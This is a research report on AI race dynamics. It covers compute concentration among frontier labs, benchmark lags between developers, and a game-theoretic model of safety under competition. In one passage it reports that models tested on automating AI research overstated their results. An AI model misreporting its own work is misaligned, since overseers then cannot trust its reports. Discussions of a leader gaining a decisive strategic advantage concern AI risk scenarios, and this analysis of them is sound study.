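The AI Futures Project pointed out that national totals matter less to a race than how much compute a single project can gather. American compute is spread over several competitors and many other uses, so China could catch up with individual American laboratories by pooling its own. The group imagined a national project that combined two-thirds of China's compute. Based on ownership figures for the end of 2025, that project would have had about 670,000 H100-equivalents, about the same as SpaceXAI. Even a project with all of China's compute would have been smaller than Anthropic. China could thus have created a sixth large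 competitor, but not the leader, unless it also had far more smuggled or rented compute than the estimates suggest.

### Counting models instead of compute

Counting models gives a very different result. In *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy*, Akimitsu (2026) calculated a concentration index of around 490 for developers of frontier models in 2025, which is what about 20 equal firms would produce. When the same kind of data was grouped by country, the index was 5,539 in 2026.

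The figure for developers is low because it is based on the number of models each one releases. Each model counts equally, however much compute its training used, so a firm that publishes many small models looks larger than one that publishes a single huge model. The count included 164 models for 2025, far more than the five largest developers are likely to have released. An index of 490 based on releases is therefore compatible with an index of 2,210 for compute among the top five.

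The country figure is less reliable, because it rests on only 23 models released up to July 2026, and Akimitsu calls it provisional. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones released 68. Those shares give an index of between about 4,040 and 4,150, depending on how the other 17 models were divided. Releases were still highly concentrated, but the two countries had similar shares.

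Counting models shows a close contest between two countries, but counting chips gives a higher index and puts one country far ahead. If the United States and China were the only two countries and the ratio of their compute were 9 to 1, the index would be 90² + 10² = 8,200. At 7 to 1, it would be about 7,800.

Measuring usage gives yet another result. Akimitsu found an index of 1,149 for the companies whose models people used through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. No company had as much as a fifth of the traffic, and Chinese models had about 66% of it. But OpenRouter is a single platform, and its figures leave out customers who go directly to OpenAI or Anthropic.

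A developer with mostly new chips may have more useful capacity than its total in H100-equivalents implies. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times.

Of these measures, the compute each developer uses is the most relevant to a race to build AGI, because it most closely reflects what a project can put into its next model. Model counts show how many organisations can build something near the frontier, not how many could plausibly finish first.

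### A near-tie and then a steep drop

The five largest developers are closer together in compute than expected under any of the three distributions described earlier. On a scale where the largest developer's compute is 100, the five have 100, 91, 68, 57 and 36. Five projects drawn from a uniform distribution would average 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 on the same scale. The second-largest project would average only 56 under an exponential distribution and only 20 under the heavy-tailed example.

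The comparison is slightly unfair because these five are the top of a longer list, not a random sample. But in the heavy-tailed example, the ratio between first and second doesn't depend on the list's length, and it would be 1.10 or less only about one time in nine. The small gap between the top two is therefore mild evidence against that distribution.

The drop after fifth place is harder to reconcile with the heavy-tailed example. A Chinese company with a third of all the chips in China would have about half as much compute as SpaceXAI, and DeepSeek and Reflection AI appear to have much less than that. In the example, the sixth project would be less than half the size of the fifth only about 1% of the time. The example also puts the widest gap between the first and second projects, whereas the widest gap among real developers seems to come after the top five. A large, unmeasured effort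 at Amazon or Microsoft would move the drop down a place or two but wouldn't remove it.

The concentration index is poorly suited to this distribution of compute. If ten more developers with 100,000 H100-equivalents each were added to the five in the calculation, the index would fall from about 2,210 to about 1,650, and the field would no longer count as highly concentrated by the American antitrust standard. Yet the ten newcomers together would have less compute than Anthropic, and OpenAI and DeepMind would be as close in compute as before.

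## How far apart the projects' models are, and whether leads last

Compute drops steeply below the five largest developers, but the capabilities of the projects' models do not. In August 2026, the best model from Moonshot, a Chinese developer that almost certainly had much less compute than any of the five, scored as high as Google's best.

The broadest comparison comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the overlapping results of different models. It sets the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150. It intends a ten-point gain to represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale, but Lewis thinks no index has this property. When the index was new, a five-point gain roughly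 matched a doubling of a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete about half the time.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set a record score of 174, up from 169. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it by 17 November, and neither developer had a measurable lead over the other. Epoch AI calculated that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain equals about four months of progress. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on its own index.

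### The developers behind the leaders

Google was next, with Gemini 4 Argon scoring 166 in October, three points below the record at the time, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is eight points below Fable 5.2, a gap of about seven months if scores rise 14 points a year. The gap is shorter when measured by release dates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which also scored 166, came out around 1 September, so Google was about three months behind in early December.

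The two figures differ because progress sped up. The record rose from 162.5 in June to 174 in November, a rate of about 27 points a year. At that rate, gaining eight points takes three and a half months. Measuring the lag from the release of the model that the follower has matched avoids having to choose a rate. Google has released newer versions of Gemini 4 since October, so its true lag may be even shorter.

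Epoch AI has published scores for all the main developers up to mid-August 2026. The table lists each developer's best model as of 13 August. The last column shows the number of months since another developer's public model first reached the same score.

| Developer | Best model | Score | 90% interval | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 0 | 0 |
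| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 153.4–157.8 | 7.3 | 6.2 |

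Anthropic and OpenAI were close together. The other six were about five to seven points behind them and within about two points of one another, and the intervals are so wide that the order of those six means little. It matters more that three Chinese developers were level with Google, SpaceXAI and Meta. If DeepSeek has about 1% of the world's compute, Meta's laboratory had roughly six times as much as DeepSeek at the end of 2025, yet their best models had the same score.

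Moonshot has since moved closer to the front. It publishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a second index from Artificial Analysis to measure how many days open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because a follower's lag grows by a day every day until its next release. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Amazon owns far more compute than any Chinese company, although a model it gives away may not be its best.

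The gap is somewhat larger by other measures. A Mozilla report put China's open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best of them in cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. It scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of the Epoch index, against 171 for the two leading models.

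### How long leads have lasted

Based on published scores, OpenAI had the highest-scoring public model on all but 39 of the 635 days from 12 September 2024 to 9 June 2026. Google took the record twice and lost it within about three weeks each time. Anthropic then passed OpenAI in June 2026.

OpenAI's rank as the leading developer was much steadier than the size of its lead. When it released o1 in December 2024, it was 7.5 points ahead of Google, the next developer. DeepSeek's R1 reduced the lead to 3.0 points in January, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced it to 0.9 in February. The original lead was equal to six months of progress at the average pace, but it nearly disappeared in ten weeks. In 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro put OpenAI 5.8 points ahead of Anthropic on 23 April, but Anthropic was ahead 47 days later.

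Leads measured this way are widest on the day of a release and shrink when the next developer releases a model, so a single reading is weak evidence of which project is actually ahead. DeepSeek's position in January 2025 is still striking, because for a month it had the second-best public scores of any developer in the world with a small fraction of its rivals' chips.

### What public scores leave out

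The largest omission is unreleased models. Raschka noted that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models. If the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower does, the true lead is longer than the public one by the difference. For example, if the leader tests each model privately for three months and the follower for one, a public lead of two months is a true lead of four. If the follower holds its models back for longer, the true lead is shorter than the public one. Two projects that look tied may also be at different stages.

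Access also varies in less obvious ways. Google gave partners Gemini 4 Argon two weeks before the public got it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable, which most customers use, has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic's own capabilities in those fields are therefore closer to Mythos's than to Fable's. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew both from all users after the US government intervened, as *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second* recounts, though Anthropic's researchers still knew how to build the model.

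Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argued in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so no single set can track the gap between open and closed models over several years. The Epoch index avoids this problem by linking old benchmarks to new ones, but developers can still tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If they do, the index understates how far open-weight models are behind closed ones.

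Evidence from practical work supports the same conclusion. Cloutier and colleagues claimed that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work despite its high scores, but they thought Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic's customers pay for. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks taken from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. Mantell and Stewart reported that closed models did best on the well-defined tasks and that open-weight models struggled even with those. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that neither of these leading models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

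A five-point gain on the index also doesn't mean an equal gain in every skill. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 scored much higher than Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks, barely higher on others, and lower on a few. A project could therefore lead on the index but trail in the skill that matters most for building its next model.

Most of these omissions make followers, especially open-weight developers, look closer to the leaders than they are. But their effect would have to be very large for the gaps between models to be anything like the gaps in compute.

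### Why a large gap in compute can give a small lead

Part of the explanation is that capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each further step in capability needs several times as much compute. The other part is that all the projects are growing very fast. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given result, by an estimated threefold to sixfold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives the growth of "effective compute", the compute that would have been needed to do as well without the better algorithms.

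Suppose that a leader has ten times a follower's compute, that both fleets grow fourfold a year, and that ideas spread freely, so both projects always use the same algorithms. With algorithms improving sixfold, each project's effective compute grows 4 × 6 = 24-fold a year. The follower reaches the leader's present level when its own effective compute has grown tenfold. In general,

lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute),

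which here is 2.30 ÷ 3.18 = 0.72 years, or about nine months. A hundredfold ratio would only double the lag, to about 17 months. Slower growth lengthens it. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues adopt as a conservative figure, a tenfold ratio is worth exactly a year.

The next table applies the formula to the compute estimates for the end of 2025, with 24-fold growth, and compares the results with the lags in August 2026.

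| Developer | OpenAI's compute divided by this developer's | Lag by the formula (months) | Lag by public scores (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.1 | 0.4 | 5.3 |
| Anthropic | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Meta | 1.8 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| SpaceXAI | 2.7 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek | about 11 | 9.0 | 6.2 |

The formula gets the scale of the lags right, since it turns an elevenfold gap in compute into a lag of less than a year. But it is poor at predicting the differences between developers. It puts DeepSeek seven months behind Meta, when they were level. Google's lag was largely a matter of timing, because its best model in August came from Flash, its line of smaller and cheaper models, and two months later it was much closer. Meta's lag has no such obvious explanation. As Mertens and colleagues' results would suggest, compute sets rough limits on what a project can achieve, but how well the project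 uses it also matters a lot.

### Spreading ideas, staff and distillation

DeepSeek did better than its compute implies, and borrowed ideas are a likely reason. The best-documented case is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first ones on 12 September 2024. According to Epoch AI's list, DeepSeek followed on 20 January 2025, Google on 21 January and Anthropic on 24 February. The idea was important, since the yearly rise in the top score went from about 6 points to about 14. Rivals still released their own versions only four to five and a half months later, although OpenAI had not published its method.

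In the formula, a delay of that kind increases the lag by the length of the delay multiplied by the share of growth that comes from algorithms. With fourfold growth in compute and sixfold in algorithms, this share is ln 6 ÷ ln 24, or 56%, so a four-month delay adds a little over two months. Secrecy therefore helps a leader only slightly unless it lasts a year or more. Keeping methods secret that long is hard when researchers change employers and take what they know with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example.

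A follower can also learn directly from the leader's model through distillation, which means collecting the stronger model's answers to a huge number of questions and training its own model to produce similar ones. This saves the follower much of the trial and error that went into the original, so it can shorten the lag. But the follower has to wait until it can use the stronger model, and imitation alone gives it no obvious way to surpass that model.

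A leader can protect its lead by withholding its model or making it less useful to competitors. *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second* reports that Anthropic planned to covertly weaken Claude Fable 5 for researchers trying to develop competing AI with it, but dropped the plan after an outcry over users not being told. Both measures reduce the leader's revenue, which comes from selling access to the same model.

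In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave reason to reconsider the formula's assumptions. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders had usually overestimated how many it used. A small competitor could manage a run of 10^26 operations, which would take less than three weeks on 160,000 H100s working at 40% of their theoretical 16-bit speed.

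Kaplan's account casts doubt on the fourfold growth in training compute, at least for Anthropic. If training compute did not grow at all and algorithms improved sixfold a year, a tenfold ratio would mean a lag of 15 months instead of nine. The estimate would also depend entirely on the assumption that ideas spread freely, because each month's delay in getting new algorithms would add a full month to the lag. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. On this view, a big project's advantage is mainly that it can run more experiments, and the advantage lasts only as long as the results stay inside the company.

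### Why leads might widen

That could change if AI does more of the research. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains the best-known version of this argument. It compares how long AI takes to go from about human level to far beyond it with how far the second project trails the first. If the transition takes weeks and the follower is months behind, the leader finishes before anyone else has properly started, and may gain a decisive strategic advantage. If the transition takes decades, several projects will probably go through it together. By public scores, Anthropic and OpenAI are so close that only an extremely fast transition would leave one of them alone in front. Google and Moonshot are about three months behind, so a somewhat slower transition would also leave them behind.

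A feedback loop might make the transition fast, because AI that speeds up AI research leads to better AI, which speeds up research further. Genewein and colleagues point out that this could in principle make the growth rate keep rising. They expect frictions to slow growth eventually, as in other finite systems, but nobody knows when, since the automation of AI research has only just begun.

If AI speeds up research, a lead can grow in points while staying the same in months. A follower four months behind a leader that improves by 14 points a year is 4.7 points behind. Suppose AI doubles each project's speed once the project reaches a certain level. The leader reaches that level first and pulls away until the follower reaches it four months later. From then on the gap is 9.3 points, but the follower is still four months behind. With a tenfold speedup, the gap would be 47 points, nearly the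 48 points between GPT-4 and the present record. Faster research is therefore enough to make a small lead powerful, even if followers keep catching up as quickly as they do now.

The leader's lead in months can grow only if it has something that followers can't get. It might keep its best models to itself or be able to run more of them. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in the autumn of 2026, at list prices. That is about $600,000 over 250 working days, so a project with 15 researchers would have to spend $9 million a year to match it.

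The evidence that AI already speeds up research is substantial. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate closely. The public record has risen at nearly twice its earlier rate since June, which fits the estimate, but five months of noisy scores are weak evidence.

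OpenAI published its own figures that month, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. In October its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. The improvement is impressive, but researchers still have to do the work that agents can't complete alone, and that work may limit the pace of research.

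The AI Futures Project went furthest. Its November update says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, a view all its authors share. It puts the chance of AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. The forecast is based mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up work at a single laboratory, so it adds little independent evidence for that speed-up.

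None of this evidence shows a lead widening yet. Anthropic and OpenAI both report heavy use of AI in research, but they were tied in November. Followers can also rent the leaders' public models to speed up their own work.

### Why leads might stay small

Robin Hanson, an economist, argued on his blog Overcoming Bias that AI progress will be spread across the world rather than concentrated in one system. A team would jump far ahead only if it found one very large advance, and research on innovation suggests that most of the value comes from many small ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of this view, had offered AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample, because it discarded all human knowledge of Go and played better without it. Hanson replied that one large advance should not change anyone's estimate much, just as one big earthquake doesn't change the expected distribution of earthquakes,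 though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

Hanson also proposed a test. If machine learning advanced in unusually large steps, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of citations. But citations follow nearly the same distribution in most fields once they are adjusted for each field's average. Hanson conceded that citations might reflect a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its contribution, though he thought this unlikely. One of his readers raised a better objection, pointing out that the small improvements that led to the atomic bomb each added nothing to the yield of any weapon, but together raised it from zero to 22 kilotons.

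AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examined past jumps in technology. It measured each jump by how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same gain. Single advances worth more than about ten years were rare, and the group had verified only around five. The first reasoning models were one of the most important advances of their period, but the jump was much smaller. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 6.6 points above the best earlier model, a gain worth about 13 months at the old rate of 6 points a year. Others had copied the advance by the following spring.

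Small steps don't rule out a feedback loop, though. A leader could pull away through thousands of minor improvements if each one arrived a little sooner than the last, so Hanson's argument only partly answers Bostrom's worry. AI Impacts replied that feedback of this kind is common but very rarely goes fast and far enough to dominate everything else, so one needs a specific reason to think AI will be different. That was a fair reply when there were no measurements. METR's estimate now provides such a reason, although a doubling is much less than an explosion.

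The group argued that by the time the first project had AGI, it and its rivals would already be running many copies of slightly worse models. This is a good answer to the related idea that that project would leap ahead because it could run a vast number of copies of its AGI.

The strongest recent evidence for slow loops is *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, an experiment that Epoch AI published in October 2026. It tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

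This is compatible with METR's finding, since AI may be very good at carrying out well-specified research and poor at deciding what to try. Models showed the same pattern in Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work, falling short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results, as Mantell and Stewart described. But the experiment covers a single task, and its result may not hold for long. Its two main models scored about 161 and 162 on the capabilities index, and the record is now about 12 points higher, which is ten months of progress at the average rate.

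### What would settle the question

The lag in months between the leader and its followers would distinguish the two views better than the gap in points, which would not separate them because it grows with faster progress even if followers keep pace. If ideas go on spreading and no project has its own way of speeding up research, the lag should stay about the same however fast the leader moves. If AI-driven research favours whichever project is in front, the lag should grow with each generation of models.

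So far the lag behind the leaders has not lengthened. By Raschka's figures, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the closest, at 64 days, even though the leaders seemed to be speeding up at the time. Amazon's Ergo, at 175 days, is the exception, and Amazon has never been near the front.

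If several releases in a row from Google and Moonshot were more than six months behind the leaders, that would be good evidence that the lead was growing. Public releases alone can't establish this, because a leader that keeps its best models private will look closer to its followers than it is. An evaluator would need the kind of access METR had at Anthropic, but at two or more developers at once, to compare their best internal models on the same date. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the difference should show up within about a year.

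## The uniform-capability race model and what skew does to it

A lead makes AGI safer only if the leader uses some of it to take precautions. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues built a mathematical model of how much of its lead a self-interested leader would use this way, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Theorists still cite it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for example, credits it with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives.

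### How the model works

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn from a uniform distribution between 0 and a ceiling µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AGI first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

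A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team values that at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs.

One unit of capability is the amount a project gives up to make its AGI completely safe. If complete safety would take a year of extra work, a project three months ahead of its nearest rival has a lead of 0.25.

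### What teams know about one another

The answer depends on what the teams know. If no team knows any capability, even its own, all of them choose the same safety. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − e)s, so the extra chance gains the team (ε/µ) × es. But the cut also adds ε of risk in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is

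1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

If each team knows only its own capability x, weaker teams take more risks. Safety is x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team always wins, and the risk is

1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ is below en − e + 1,

(en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)µ^n) otherwise.

The original prints the numerator of the upper formula as "µn", which means µ multiplied by n and not µ to the power n.

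If every team knows every capability, the risk is

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is below e,

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n) otherwise.

The table applies these formulas with µ = 1.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Their own capability | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
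| Everyone's capability | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.67 |

Armstrong and colleagues drew two main lessons from results like these. Ignorance is safest, and extra teams usually make things worse.

Even with uniform capabilities, extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own strength. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes less likely as teams are added. When all capabilities are public, the same change raises the risk from 10% to 22%, because the strongest team is more likely to have a rival close behind.

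### Why only the lead matters when capabilities are public

The public case fits today's leading developers best, since outsiders can compare their released models. It is also the easiest to extend to other distributions of capability.

Suppose that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the runner-up has to accept a safety just below s − Δ, and that is also the most it can expect to gain from winning. If it accepts defeat instead, it gets (1 − e)s. It is indifferent between the two when

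s − Δ = (1 − e)s, or s = Δ/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead Δ is at least e. If it were any safer than Δ/e, the runner-up would overtake it, and being less safe would add risk for no benefit. Teams further back would have to cut safety even more to win, so they are not tempted either. With a lead of 0.25, the risk of disaster is 75% at e = 1 and 50% at e = 0.5.

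This argument holds for any distribution of capabilities. The overall risk is the average of max(0, 1 − Δ/e), so the number of teams and the concentration of resources matter only if they change Δ, the lead of first place over second.

Armstrong and colleagues gave all teams the same enmity but mentioned unequal enmities as a possible refinement. The leader would then have to deter every follower, so its safety would be the smallest value of Δ/e among them. Suppose again that complete safety would delay the leader by a year. The leader's safety would be 0.42 against a rival two months behind with an enmity of 0.4, but only 0.33 against a rival four months behind with an enmity of 1. An American laboratory might therefore give up more safety because of a hostile Chinese project than because of a domestic competitor that is closer behind.

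### Replacing the uniform distribution

The calculations below are original to this report. They keep the public-case rules from Armstrong and colleagues' paper and change only the distribution of capability.

Let S(x) be the chance that a team's capability exceeds x, and let y be the capability of the runner-up. The leader is then a random team that happened to land above y, so the chance that its lead exceeds some amount d is

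S(y + d)/S(y).

Adding teams tends to raise y, because the second-best of ten is usually better than the second-best of five. As in the earlier examples, what this does to the lead depends on the distribution:

- In a uniform distribution the ratio is (µ − y − d)/(µ − y), which falls as y rises. Extra teams narrow the lead.
- In an exponential distribution the ratio is exp(−d/mean). It does not contain y, so extra teams leave the lead unchanged on average.
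- In a Pareto distribution with exponent v, the ratio is (y/(y + d))^v, which rises with y. Extra teams widen the lead.

Auction research had already produced the corresponding results for average gaps. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the gap between the top two bids is the buyer's profit. *Heavy Tails Make Happy Buyers* (Bax, 2020) showed that adding bidders leaves the average gap unchanged if valuations are exponentially distributed and widens it if they are Pareto distributed. *Expected difference of order statistics in terms of hazard rate* (Tsirelson, 2019) showed that the average gap shrinks as teams are added whenever the hazard rate rises with capability. The hazard rate at a given capability is the density of teams there divided by the share of teams above it. The bell curve has a rising hazard rate, so the average gap shrinks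 as it does for the uniform distribution.

The next table gives the average lead and the risk at e = 1. All three distributions have a mean capability of 0.5, and the Pareto distribution has an exponent of 2.

| Distribution | Lead, 2 teams | Risk, 2 teams | Lead, 5 teams | Risk, 5 teams | Lead, 10 teams | Risk, 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33 | 0.667 | 0.17 | 0.833 | 0.09 | 0.909 |
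| Exponential | 0.50 | 0.568 | 0.50 | 0.568 | 0.50 | 0.568 |
| Pareto | 0.33 | 0.754 | 0.51 | 0.674 | 0.71 | 0.602 |

The effect of adding teams reverses under the Pareto distribution, but a heavy tail doesn't always make the race safer. With two teams, the Pareto distribution is the most dangerous of the three. Its average lead is the same as in the uniform case, but about a quarter of that average comes from the part of very long leads beyond 1, which adds no safety because a leader that far ahead is already completely safe. Most of the time, both teams are near the bottom of the distribution and close together. The Pareto case becomes safer than the exponential one only when there are at least 14 teams.

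The same patterns appear with other parameter values. With a Pareto exponent of 1.25, the heavy-tailed example used earlier, the risk falls from about 0.76 with two teams to 0.64 with five. If mean capability is 2 instead of 0.5, all the risks are lower. As the number of teams grows from two to five, the uniform risk still rises, from 0.23 to 0.45, the exponential risk stays at 0.21, and the Pareto risk (with an exponent of 2) falls from 0.44 to 0.35.

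### Which distribution fits AGI projects

Compute can have a heavy-tailed distribution without capability having one. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, as it roughly does, then Pareto-distributed compute produces exponentially distributed capability, and the number of projects has no effect on the average lead. If compute were exponentially distributed, its logarithm would have a rising hazard rate, and extra projects would narrow the average lead. For extra projects to widen it, compute would need a heavier tail than a Pareto distribution.

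For example, if compute has a Pareto exponent of 1.25 and effective compute grows 24-fold a year, the average lead is 1/1.25 ÷ ln 24 = 0.25 years, or three months, for any number of projects. In this version of the model, the risk at e = 1 would be about 37% if complete safety took three months of work and 75% if it took a year, regardless of the number of projects.

Bax's proof also gives a condition that can be checked against real data. Adding a team widens the average lead only if, in the enlarged field, the average gap between first and second place is more than twice the average gap between second and third. In a uniform distribution the two average gaps are equal, and in a Pareto distribution with exponent 2 the top one is four times as large. In August 2026, Anthropic's best public score was 0.8 points above OpenAI's, which was 4.4 points above Moonshot's, so the top gap was less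 than a fifth of the next one.

This suggests that another project drawn from the same distribution would narrow the lead. The evidence is weak, however, because the rule concerns averages and this is only one field of projects at one date. If capabilities were exponentially distributed, the gap between first and second place would be this small relative to the gap between second and third about one time in twelve.

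Most real entrants start far below the top. A project that ranks third or lower leaves Δ unchanged, so it does not affect the risk in the public case, whatever the distribution. When teams are independent random draws, a newcomer to a field of n ranks in the top two with probability 2/(n + 1). The small projects that the 2020 survey added to the 2017 list would have made no difference in this model.

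### When capabilities are secret

The formula Δ/e applies only when capabilities are public. The other two cases need a new solution for each distribution, because a team that doesn't know its rivals' capabilities has to act on its odds of passing one of them.

When teams know nothing about any team's capability, each team's choice of safety depends on how much a small cut in safety would raise its chance of winning. *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* (Ryvkin and Drugov, 2020) derives the same quantity for contests decided by effort and luck. Here, cutting safety corresponds to effort and unknown capability to luck. The paper's result implies that equilibrium safety is 1/(eh), where h is the average hazard rate at the runner-up's position. Adding teams moves the runner-up higher in the capability distribution, which raises h if the distribution is uniform,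 leaves it unchanged if exponential and lowers it if Pareto.

When each team knows only its own capability, safety rises with capability x at the rate

1 − e(n − 1) × s(x) × f(x)/F(x),

where F(x) is the share of teams below x and f(x) is the density of teams at x. For a uniform distribution f(x)/F(x) is 1/x, and the solution is the straight line that Armstrong and colleagues found. Other distributions give curves.

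The table shows the results at e = 1 and a mean capability of 0.5. Each cell gives the risk for two teams, then for five.

| Distribution | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.50, 0.80 | 0.67, 0.83 | 0.67, 0.83 |
| Exponential | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.57, 0.57 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 0.84, 0.77 | 0.75, 0.67 | 0.75, 0.67 |

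Adding teams has an effect in the same direction in all three columns, so the direction does not depend on public information here. The advantage of ignorance does not hold under the Pareto distribution, where teams that know nothing are the most dangerous. Most teams are bunched near the bottom, and a team that doesn't know its position must assume it is probably one of them, where a small cut in safety would take it past many rivals. A team that knew it was far ahead would have room to be careful.

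### Paying rivals to lose

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the model to test a windfall clause, which is a commitment by AI developers to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. If all developers sign, one that loses the race is less badly off, because much of the prize goes to something it also values.

In the model this works entirely through enmity. If firms pledge a share τ of the prize, and regard a donation as some fraction w as bad as a disaster, enmity falls from e to

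e(1 − τ)/(1 − τw).

If two firms with µ = 2 and e = 0.5 pledge half of the prize and w is 0.4, enmity falls to 0.31 and the risk of disaster drops from 23% to 15%. If they pledge everything, enmity is zero and the winner can choose complete safety. Bova and colleagues found that both firms would gain from pledging everything as long as w was no higher than about 0.4, since the extra safety would be worth more to them than the lost profits.

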